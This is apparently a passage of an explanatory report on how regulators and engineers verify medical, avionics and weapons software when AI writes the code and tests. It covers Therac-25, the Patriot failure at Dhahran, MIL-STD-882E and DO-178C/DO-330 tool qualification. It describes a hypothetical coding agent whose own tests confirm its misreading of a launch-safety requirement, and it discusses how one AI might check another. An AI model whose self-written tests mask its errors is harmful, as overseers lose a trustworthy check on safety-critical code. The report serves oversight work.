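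Engineers could produce that evidence by giving the generator requirements for which they had already worked out the right tests. They could also run its tests on pump programs with known faults, including one that resets the total on the clock hour, and count how many faults the tests catch. The FDA recommends keeping a record of the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems found, and who did the testing and when. It also expects software to stay validated throughout its life, so the manufacturer would need to reassess the generator whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. Suppliers may reveal little about such changes. The FDA accepts that customers sometimes have limited information and suggests combining whatever sources they can get, such as certifications and the supplier's own test records.

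### Rules for code and tests written by AI

Outsiders cannot easily tell how widely device makers already use AI for code and tests. IEC 62304 requires the development plan for Class C software to list the tools used, but these plans are usually confidential.

Under the FDA's general rules, the manufacturer is responsible for showing that device software is validated, whoever or whatever produced it. Neither the quality-system rule nor the two guidance documents contain a provision specifically for code or tests written by a language model. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, and does not distinguish human code from AI code.

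Regulators have written much more about devices that contain AI, such as a scanner that uses a trained model to find tumors, than about devices such as a pump whose ordinary code was written by an AI. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices and the EU's guidance of June 2025 on medical devices under its AI Act both concern the first kind.

The FDA does regulate automated checking in one narrow area, label inspection. Manufacturers may use automatic readers, but a designated person must then examine at least a representative sample of the labels those readers have checked. The FDA explains that companies have had to recall devices after automatic readers missed label errors. Many automatic readers check only the basic label and not details that vary, such as the expiration date. AI-written tests can also leave important details unchecked, but the rule doesn't require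 a person to examine a sample of those tests.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known failure of medical software shows what different checks can and can't catch. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs the events. Three patients died from the overdoses. A fourth died of her cancer, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed it replaced. A woman in Georgia lost a breast and the use of her arm.

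The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about a hundred times stronger, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The strong current was extremely dangerous if the turntable was in the electron position.

That happened twice at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and continued. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program did not detect a correction made during that time. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays, while another read the corrected entry and moved the turntable for electrons. The screen showed the correct treatment. This kind of fault, in which the result depends on the timing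 of events, is called a race condition.

A second person testing the program might not have found the fault, which appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the hospital's physicist explained that speed mattered. A tester working from the requirements, human or AI, would have needed to try corrections at different times and check the turntable and beam instead of the screen. A reviewer who traced how the parts of the program shared data could have found the fault without running the program. IEC 62304's Class C criteria now cover event order and data flow, which helps reviewers look for this kind of problem.

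The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program used a variable to show whether it still had to check the turntable's position, with zero meaning that no check was necessary. The setup routine added one to this variable each time it ran, instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button just as the variable returned to zero. Ordinary testing of the whole machine would rarely hit the fault, but a unit test that ran the routine 256 times would have triggered it, and a careful code reviewer could have spotted it.

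AECL did little of this checking. One person had developed the software over several years, with very little documentation, and the company did most of its testing on the complete machine. It did not have the code independently reviewed before selling the Therac-25.

No software tester could have corrected AECL's decision to remove hardware protection from the Therac-25. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, but the Therac-25 relied on software instead. The Therac-20's program turned out to contain the same race condition, but on that machine it blew fuses and harmed nobody. A safety analysis of the whole machine should have caught the missing interlocks. AECL had carried one out in 1983, but it excluded programming errors on the assumption that testing had already dealt with most of them.

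## Who checks weapons and defense software

No outside regulator has to approve an American weapon before the military uses it. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War in recent documents) writes the safety rules, buys the weapon, oversees its testing and decides which remaining risks to accept. Independent checking therefore depends on keeping offices within the department separate from each other. In 2025 the department cut the staff of its independent testing office by more than half, and in 2026 it encouraged its programmers to use AI more.

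### Grading software by severity and control

The department's general safety standard is *MIL-STD-882E*. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on the defense purchasing reference site AcqNotes, dates the current version to September 27, 2023. A successor may follow, since a working group had identified 62 gaps by 2024, according to a National Defense Industrial Association presentation. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local Department of the Air Force safety rule, still referred to 882E in May 2026.

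DO-178C grades software by the worst effect of a failure. The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, also grades it by how much control it has. Engineers normally rate a hazard by its severity and probability, but 882E warns that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. It therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. NDIA slides reproduce the resulting matrix, shown here with a short explanation of each degree of control.

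| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in to prevent harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: a person or separate safety device has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: people use its information to make decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
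| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic outcome includes any death, and a critical one includes a permanent partial disability. The number in each cell is the software criticality index, which sets the "level of rigor", or how deeply the team must analyze and test the software. At index 1, the team analyzes the requirements, architecture, design and code, and does in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

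### A launcher that fires without a person

Suppose an air base wants a launcher whose software identifies small drones and fires interceptors at them without human approval. One of the software's requirements reads: "The software shall not launch while a friendly aircraft is within 2 km of the interceptor's planned path."

The worst outcome is that the interceptor hits a friendly helicopter and kills the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody could react in time to prevent it, so the software's control is autonomous, and the index is 1. Giving an operator a few seconds to cancel might make the launcher semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. If the operator had to press a switch that physically completed the firing circuit, and the launcher had independent backups, the index could fall to 2, and the team would no longer have to analyze the code for safety. Dropping that analysis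 makes sense only if the operator checks each target, because someone who presses the switch at every prompt adds little protection.

The matrix determines how much checking the team does, but not who does it. A coding agent might misread "within 2 km of the interceptor's planned path" as "within 2 km of the launcher". If it writes both the code and the safety tests from that reading, both will allow a launch when a helicopter is on the path, 5 km from the launcher. The team could still present those tests as its in-depth safety testing. At index 1, the team must also analyze the code, which gives it another chance to find the error if the analyst works from the requirement rather than the agent's explanation of it.

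A team can also leave some of this work undone. Another NDIA presentation lists assigning a risk level to unfinished tasks as one of its steps. Under 882E, unfinished work at index 1 counts as a high risk. The program manager must then either pay for the work or ask a senior acquisition official to accept the risk, with the agreement of a representative of the weapon's users. In civil aviation, a manufacturer that skipped the same work would have to convince a regulator with no stake in the delivery date.

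### From the contractor to the battlefield

The contractor that writes the software tests it first. Under MIL-STD-498, a Pentagon software standard from the 1990s, the people who designed or coded an item could not be responsible for its final qualification tests, although they could contribute test cases. The Pentagon canceled the standard in 1998, but a contract can still include a similar rule.

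Government developmental testing checks whether the product is maturing and meets the contract. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, tells contractors and government testers to do this testing together. It also combines developmental testing with operational testing, in which military users try the weapon in realistic conditions. The same test event can supply data for both, which evaluators judge separately for each purpose. Sharing events saves time, but a badly chosen input or a wrong expected result can then mislead both sets of evaluators.

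Weapons safety boards review the evidence before certain tests and before the weapon enters service. The Navy has the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and the Air Force has the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is a guide the services share to help programs prepare. The boards' members come from outside the program, but they mostly examine material that the program gives them. If an AI wrote the hazard analysis, the code and the tests, a board could receive a consistent set of documents based on the same misreading.

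Some programs add IV&V, under a standard such as IEEE 1012, but many rely on the other layers.

Operational testing comes last and is the best protected from the contractor's influence. Federal law bars the contractor's employees from taking part, except in jobs they would also do once the weapon was in service. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that these tests assess whether a weapon would be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. That makes them closer to validation than verification. For the drone launcher, testers might fly several drones and a helicopter at once and discover that operators can't tell which target the software has chosen.

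### The Pentagon's chief operational tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this last layer. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office to the defense secretary (2026), Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failing its tests. The director answers to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the officials who buy weapons.

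The military services usually run the tests themselves, but for programs on its oversight list, the director's office approves the test plans, watches the tests and reports independently on the results. A major program normally can't move to full production until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on the results. The office is one of the few places where someone who isn't responsible for delivering a weapon can officially report that it doesn't work.

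### Extra testing for autonomous weapons

Weapons such as the drone launcher also fall under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

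The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and consider an enemy who adapts. If the software changes after initial operational testing, the team must run regression tests, which check that the change has not broken something that worked before. The directive favors automating these tests where feasible and requires them to identify any new operating states. AI could do much of this work well, but regression tests preserve whatever behavior the test writers thought was correct. If the launcher's original tests measured 2 km from the wrong place, the regression tests would keep that error in every later version.

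Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval some operator-supervised systems that defend bases against fast or massed attacks. The drone launcher might qualify for the exemption, but it would still need the testing. The definitions behind these rules are important and still disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them rather than starting again.

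### Cuts to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the director's office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, down from a staff of 94, most of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

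The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. An appendix to its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. (The letter from Senator Warren's office cites GAO's briefing slides for a higher starting figure of 126.) The cyber program fell from 10 positions to 5 and then recovered to 9, while the group for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

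The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, but not all of that drop reflects weaker oversight. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, while the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The staff's accounts are evidence of greater risk, but GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a defect the office would otherwise have caught.

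The same staff feared that the services could avoid some operational and live-fire tests by choosing the "middle tier of acquisition," a route for prototyping and fielding weapons quickly. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts that used this route.

Outsiders now see less of the office's work as well. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026) attributes the removal to fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the reports. That fear is plausible, since a model can search decades of reports for a recurring weakness. But the removal prevents independent engineers from learning what kinds of faults military testing finds.

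### The case for speed

Supporters of the changes argue that slow delivery also leads to deaths, because soldiers must fight with what they have. As Hegseth put it in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The problem is real. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that since 1990 the costliest weapons programs had wasted billions of dollars and often delivered nothing usable.

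In March 2025, Hegseth had already ordered programs to use an existing software acquisition pathway that aims to deliver a first usable product less than a year after funding, according to The Stack's *Pentagon CIO launches sprint to slash software procurement friction*. The next month, the DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) set out to change how the department buys, tests and authorizes secure software. In November 2026, Hegseth issued a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons like the launcher in the example, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

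Testing doesn't have to slow development. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for involving testers early, testing repeatedly and gathering user feedback throughout. Finding a misread requirement in the second month costs much less than finding it after production has begun. But this approach takes more of the testers' time, so it is hard to combine with a smaller testing office. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations by August 2026. Automation could make up for part of the shortage of testers' time, and Senator Warren's office asks in the letter how the testing office will measure its performance if AI takes over some of its staff's duties.

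### Official rules for AI-written code and tests

In February 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI coding tools that it could offer across the department. In the request, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*, it complained that military developers lacked tools "commonplace in the commercial sector". The Department of War's website *#AI4SDLC* also offers advice on using AI to design, build, test and deploy software.

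The September 2026 instruction turned this encouragement into policy. It calls AI a "force multiplier" for software development and tells programs to automate testing as far as practical. It also sets limits:

- AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and developers remain accountable for it.
- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions.
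- AI-written code, explicitly including automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand.
- Programs must record which models and versions they used to generate or test software.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the language on accountability as a sign that staff could be held personally responsible for failures, which gives them a reason to review carefully. But the section on AI does not require a reviewer other than the developer who prompted the model, and it does not forbid using one model for both the code and the tests. An engineer could have a model write the launcher's code and then the tests, approve both and comply with that section.

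The record of models may be the most useful of these rules. It would show an outside evaluator that the same model wrote the launch logic and its tests, so the evaluator could demand a separate set of tests. But the record only helps if someone has the time and authority to act on it. FDA rules contain no similar requirement for device software.

The instruction also requires operational testers to accept "validated automated test artifacts" as evidence if they are realistic enough. If testers validate these artifacts by checking only that the tests ran and passed, a misreading by the contractor's agent could carry through to the final operational evaluation. The instruction still requires periodic, independent government tests of cybersecurity. It has no equivalent requirement for the safety logic that determines when to fire, which remains subject to the general rules on developmental and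 operational testing.

Some military engineers want to limit how much new code AI writes. Kurt Jarvis, a senior Air Force software official, prefers to use AI to find and reuse trusted code the service already has, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force Software Official*. He says AI-written code still has to go through the existing automated checks and human oversight.

### What differs from civil aviation

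Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. A civil manufacturer can show its requirements to regulators, suppliers and consultants, but only people with the right clearance and a secure room can read a classified requirement. GAO found that the testing office had lost some of its secure workspace in the reorganization. Secrecy also limits which AI models developers can use. The 2026 instruction bars them from entering non-public code or documents into AI services that the department has not approved. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but if only one or two strong models are approved for a classified network, the same model is more likely to both write and check the code.

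Weapons also have to work against opponents who want them to fail. An airliner's software must cope with bad weather and broken sensors, but an enemy can study a weapon's software for weaknesses and exploit them. An enemy who learned that the launcher ignored helicopters beyond 2 km could fly a drone behind one so that the launcher would hit the helicopter. Requirements-based tests cover the situations that the requirements writers imagined, so military testers also need people who try to defeat the system.

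Missions also change faster than requirements. Airlines use a plane roughly as its designers expected, but commanders will use a weapon against whatever threat appears. Software that passed every test for its original mission may then fail in the new one, as the Patriot air-defense system did in 1991.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery protecting the air base had failed to track the missile and never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the software handled time.

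After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer could keep only 24 bits, so its value for 0.1 was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second:

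3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels so fast that this shifted the range gate by more than half a kilometer. GAO calculated the shift for several running times.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At about 20 hours the target fell outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

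The failure resulted from both the clock error and an incomplete improvement to the code. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the computer needed the difference between two times, and that the same error in both would almost have canceled out. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the program, so the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error remained. Any quick change to old code risks making the program worse, as this one did, whether a person or an AI makes it.

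GAO does not list the tests that the Patriot passed before the war, but its account of the original mission suggests why those tests missed the fault. The designers expected the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place, ran for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as the targets it was designed for. A tester who followed the original requirements would have had no reason to run it for 20 hours. Even an eight-hour test would have passed if it checked only whether the system still tracked its target, because the range gate had shifted by 20% at that point and tracking failed when the shift reached 50%. A second tester or AI model with the same requirements would probably have stopped just as early. A reviewer who worked out how the clock error grew over time could have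 found the limit without running the system.

The warning came from Israeli forces, who measured the system in its new role by attaching data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to do this for fear of causing a shutdown. On February 11 the Army's project office received the Israeli data showing the 20% shift after eight hours. It did not use the data to calculate when tracking would fail, because officials assumed that nobody ran the system that long. They released corrected software on February 16 and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and a restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

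## When an AI tool's output may be trusted without further checks

By the FDA's reasoning, the risk of a test generator depends largely on whether anyone checks its output. Civil aviation applies the same idea in much more detail. Avionics companies have long used software tools for some of the checks in DO-178C, and the committee that wrote it wanted to encourage this. According to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), the committee thought tools could be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. But a company needs evidence that a tool is good enough before it stops checking the tool's output. Producing that evidence is called tool qualification. DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification and at what level, and its companion DO-330 describes the work.

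A team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a step in DO-178C and does not verify the output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C's aim that the tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the steps it takes over. The need for qualification therefore depends on how a team uses the tool, so the same language model might need no qualification on one project and the strictest level on another.

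### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by what could go wrong if the tool made a mistake:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a code generator, which turns a design model into source code.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce other steps besides the one the tool automates.
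- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

Suppose an analyzer searches code for calculations whose results are too large for the computer to store. If it only replaces an engineer's search for the same problem, Criterion 3 applies. If the team also cancels some robustness tests because the analyzer found nothing, Criterion 2 applies. By cancelling those tests, the team removes one of the successive checks that, according to Pothon, DO-178C relies on to catch errors.

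The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems and the FAA give the same levels:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and other steps are dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
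| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the company that uses the tool writes down what it needs the tool to do, then shows that the tool does this under normal conditions on the computers its engineers will use. The company doesn't need to know how the supplier built the tool. TQL-4 adds written requirements for every function of the tool, more detail about its design, and verification that the tool meets those requirements. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing airborne software.

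A company with a qualified code generator can skip most of the review of its source code because the generator's requirements list every rule for translating the model into code, and the supplier has tested each rule. The company still has to check some things, such as how long the finished code takes to run.

### Why inserting an error is treated more strictly

At Level A, a tool that could insert an error needs TQL-1, while a tool that could only miss one needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. The difference makes sense because a checking tool does no harm unless somebody else has already made a mistake:

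chance of a fault in the aircraft = chance that somebody introduces it × chance that the checks miss it

Suppose programmers misread one requirement in 100, and a checking tool misses one in ten of those misreadings. One requirement in 1,000 is then implemented incorrectly in the aircraft. If a code generator also misreads one requirement in 100 but nobody checks its output, ten times as many are implemented incorrectly.

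This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the programmer's. If both tend to misread the same requirements, the checker might miss nine in ten misreadings instead of one in ten. Nearly one requirement in 100 would then be wrong in the aircraft, almost as many as if nobody had checked. The lower qualification levels for checking tools date from a time when the checker was usually a fixed program and the programmer was a person, so their mistakes had little in common. Those lower levels may not be appropriate for a language model that checks code from the same or a similar model.

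### Three ways to use AI at Level A

The ice-caption software from the avionics example shows how the criteria apply to AI. Suppose it is Level A and its requirement is still to light the caption when exactly one detector reports ice in flight.

An AI that writes code needs no qualification if people fully verify that code. The AI could insert an error, as in Criterion 1, but the team does all the reviews and tests that DO-178C requires for Level A code and so does not rely on the AI. Companies generally treat compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, the same way. It is unclear what counts as full verification in practice. DO-178C lists the objectives that reviewers must meet but does not measure how carefully they read, so a reviewer who approves 2,000 lines of plausible AI code in an afternoon may produce the same signed record as one who spends a week on them.

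If an AI writes the tests and people review them, the AI again needs no qualification, as long as the reviewers compare every input and expected result with the requirement. They must also look for missing tests, such as the one in which both detectors report ice. At Level A, the reviewer must be someone other than the tests' developer. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) supports counting the engineer who uses the AI as that developer. It recommends treating AI as a tool, not a person, and holds companies responsible for their evidence "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

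The rules are less clear if the team stops reviewing the tests. One of Pothon's examples of Criterion 3 is a tool that turns test cases into test procedures, the detailed steps for running them. The tool only has to translate, because people have already chosen the inputs and expected results. An AI that starts from an English requirement makes those choices itself. This use looks more like Criterion 2, because the company would also use the passing tests as evidence about the finished program, not just the tests. The company might still argue for Criterion 3 on the grounds that the AI automates only test writing. At Level A, the choice between TQL-5 (Criterion 3) and TQL-4 (Criterion 2) determines whether the company needs complete requirements for the AI.

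If an AI writes both the code and the tests, and passing the tests replaces human review, the code writing needs TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level. It falls under Criterion 1 because the code goes into the aircraft without a person having verified it. The test writing falls under Criterion 2 because the team uses the test results to justify dropping code reviews, and by itself it would need only TQL-4. DO-330 allows one tool's functions to have different levels only if something prevents the less rigorously qualified function from affecting the other's output. A coding agent that writes code and tests in one conversation has no such barrier, so the whole agent would presumably need TQL-1.

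The company could get around this by leaving the code-writing AI unqualified and presenting a separate AI as the tool that verifies its output.

### Can one AI check another?

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. According to EASA, a company that relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This largely agrees with DO-178C. The paper presents EASA's approach and is not a regulation. In it, EASA does not define "independently" or say whether another AI could do the verifying.

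An unqualified AI checker's verdict is also the output of a tool, so it can't be trusted without further checks. If nobody verifies the verdict, the company is relying on the checker and has to qualify it. Adding another unqualified AI to check the checker would repeat the problem, so the company needs a person or a qualified tool at the end of the chain.

A qualified AI checker might be acceptable. DO-330 includes a discussion, which is explanation and not binding guidance, of how a qualified tool can verify an unqualified one. Pothon lists what a company should consider:

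- whether the checker covers every verification objective that applies to the unqualified tool's output
- whether the team has set up the checker correctly
- whether a single error could affect both tools
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker

With two language models, the hardest risk to avoid would be a single error affecting both. DO-330 suggests using separate development teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches to avoid this, and it warns about components that both tools share, such as software libraries. Two sessions of one model share everything except the conversation. Separate teams develop models from two suppliers, but they may have used similar methods and trained on much of the same text. Experiments have found that different models often make the same mistakes. DO-330 calls for even more separation when DO-178C requires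 independence for the objective, as it does for most of the code and test checks at Level A.

Under a loose interpretation of these conditions, a company could avoid the hardest qualification by completing a much easier one. Using an AI to write unreviewed Level A code requires TQL-1, but qualifying a separate AI checker might take only TQL-4 or TQL-5. Relying on the easier qualification is reasonable only if the company can show that the checker catches the other AI's mistakes.

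### Why language models are hard to qualify

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualifying language models under DO-330 "currently not feasible". Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells a system for tracking and reviewing AI-generated documents, so the company benefits if its customers have to review everything. Still, there are four real obstacles to qualification.

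From TQL-4 upward, a tool's requirements must describe all its functions, and no such description exists for a language model that answers almost any request. A conventional code generator might have a rule that an "exclusive or" block in the design always becomes a particular line of code, but nobody can write down the rule by which a model turns "exactly one detector" into code. At the stricter levels, the requirements should also identify how the tool can fail and how it should respond. They can cover a missing file, but not a plausible misreading, because it looks like any other answer.

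Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce correct code one time and faulty code the next. Passing a qualification test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for these models than for a conventional tool, which gives the same result every time.

A company can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if it uses the same version for the same purpose in the same environment. Otherwise it must analyze the effect of the change and may have to repeat some of the verification. Suppliers often change their models, and if a supplier updates an online model every few months, the company might never finish requalifying the tool.

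Suppliers of the strongest models also keep most of their training data and methods secret. For commercial tools, DO-330 splits the work between the supplier, who documents and verifies the tool's development, and the user, who shows that the tool suits the project. Few suppliers of general-purpose models would have a reason to write that documentation for the small avionics market. The secrecy also makes it hard for a company to learn what two models have in common.

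Some of these obstacles do not apply at TQL-5, where the company needs neither complete requirements nor the supplier's development records. So "not feasible" may be too strong for a narrow task, such as checking whether every low-level requirement links to a plausible high-level one. The company would still have to define a correct answer and show that the model's answers meet that definition. At every level, DO-330 also requires the company to examine the tool's known problems, which for a language model would include a tendency to make things up.

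### Three possible solutions

A company can freeze a model by downloading one whose files are public and keeping that exact version. Setting it to choose the most likely word every time also mostly stops its answers from varying between runs. The FAA makes a similar distinction for AI inside aircraft. It expects to assess "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, well before AI that continues to learn, and each new version of a learned system needs its own assessment. A frozen model can still be wrong. If it misreads "exactly one" in a requirement, it will keep making that mistake, and its answer may change if someone rewords the requirement.

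Statistical evidence could replace complete requirements. As with the pump maker's test generator, the company would test the frozen model on requirements with known answers. If the model made no errors on n requirements, the company could be 95% confident that the model's true error rate was below about 3/n, as long as the sample resembled the real work. With 3,000 correct answers, the limit is about one error in 1,000. A project with 20,000 low-level requirements could still contain about 20 mistakes, which is a lot for Level A software if nothing else catches them.

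DO-178C does not require an error rate for human reviewers, and tool qualification is meant only to match the confidence provided by the steps the tool replaces. Few companies know how many errors their reviewers miss. If a company measured how many errors its reviewers and a language model each missed, and the model missed fewer, the company would have a good argument for using the model, at least where the errors the model tends to miss are not the ones the code tends to contain. The FAA acknowledges that existing aviation software is vulnerable to human error, and suggests that language models might perform some of these tasks with more assurance than people do.

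DO-330 offers a gradual way to collect such evidence. A company can first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and keep doing its other checks. If those checks never find an error that the tool missed, the company can use this record to support TQL-4 and propose dropping some of the checks. Pothon presents this as a realistic use of a tool's service history. If the tool were an AI, the company would have to use the same version throughout. It would also have to make sure that the other checks stayed thorough, because reviewers who start to trust the AI may overlook errors it missed.

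The third solution is to leave the AI unqualified and qualify a simple checker instead. For the ice caption, an engineer could write a table listing the correct result for each of the eight combinations of the three inputs. A small program would then run the AI's code on all eight and compare the results with the table. That would catch the earlier mistake of writing "or" for "exactly one". The program only compares values, so the company could describe its behavior completely and test it thoroughly. For some software, proof checkers can do a similar job by checking mathematical proofs.

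This is the most convincing of the three solutions because it doesn't depend on understanding the AI. Its main limit is that someone has to write the table, and an AI that wrote it could repeat its own misreading. The program also checks only the caption's logic, so other checks would still have to cover how quickly the caption lights up and whether the code disturbs other parts of the system.

A company could also have an AI model write the comparison program and qualify it through its own tests, since TQL-5 requires no records of the tool's development. That is fine for a program this small, as long as people write the tests and the table.

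### AI in the aircraft and AI in the office

Most new aviation rules on AI concern systems that operate in flight or air traffic control, such as software that recognizes a runway in a camera image. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In these systems, the trained model runs on the aircraft. When an AI writes conventional code for the ice caption, only the code is installed on the aircraft. Developers can apply DO-178C to that code in the usual way, so the new rules for onboard AI mostly don't cover it.

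EASA's proposed regulation, NPA 2025-07, is mainly about AI in operation. The agency published it on November 10, 2025, to apply the requirements of the European Union's AI Act to aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), it covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

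According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-regulation site 120magl, the proposal's exclusions include systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools without independent human checks. If that summary is accurate, a company could not use the proposal to justify replacing human review of Level A code with an AI.

EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its technical guide, the AI Concept Paper, in June and accepted comments until August 12. The proposal would extend the guide to more AI techniques and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. It is proposed guidance and is not legally binding.

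A diagram by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows "trustworthy AI tools" as a third project, separate from the regulation and the Concept Paper, in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. EASA's September paper is probably the best indication of where that project is heading.

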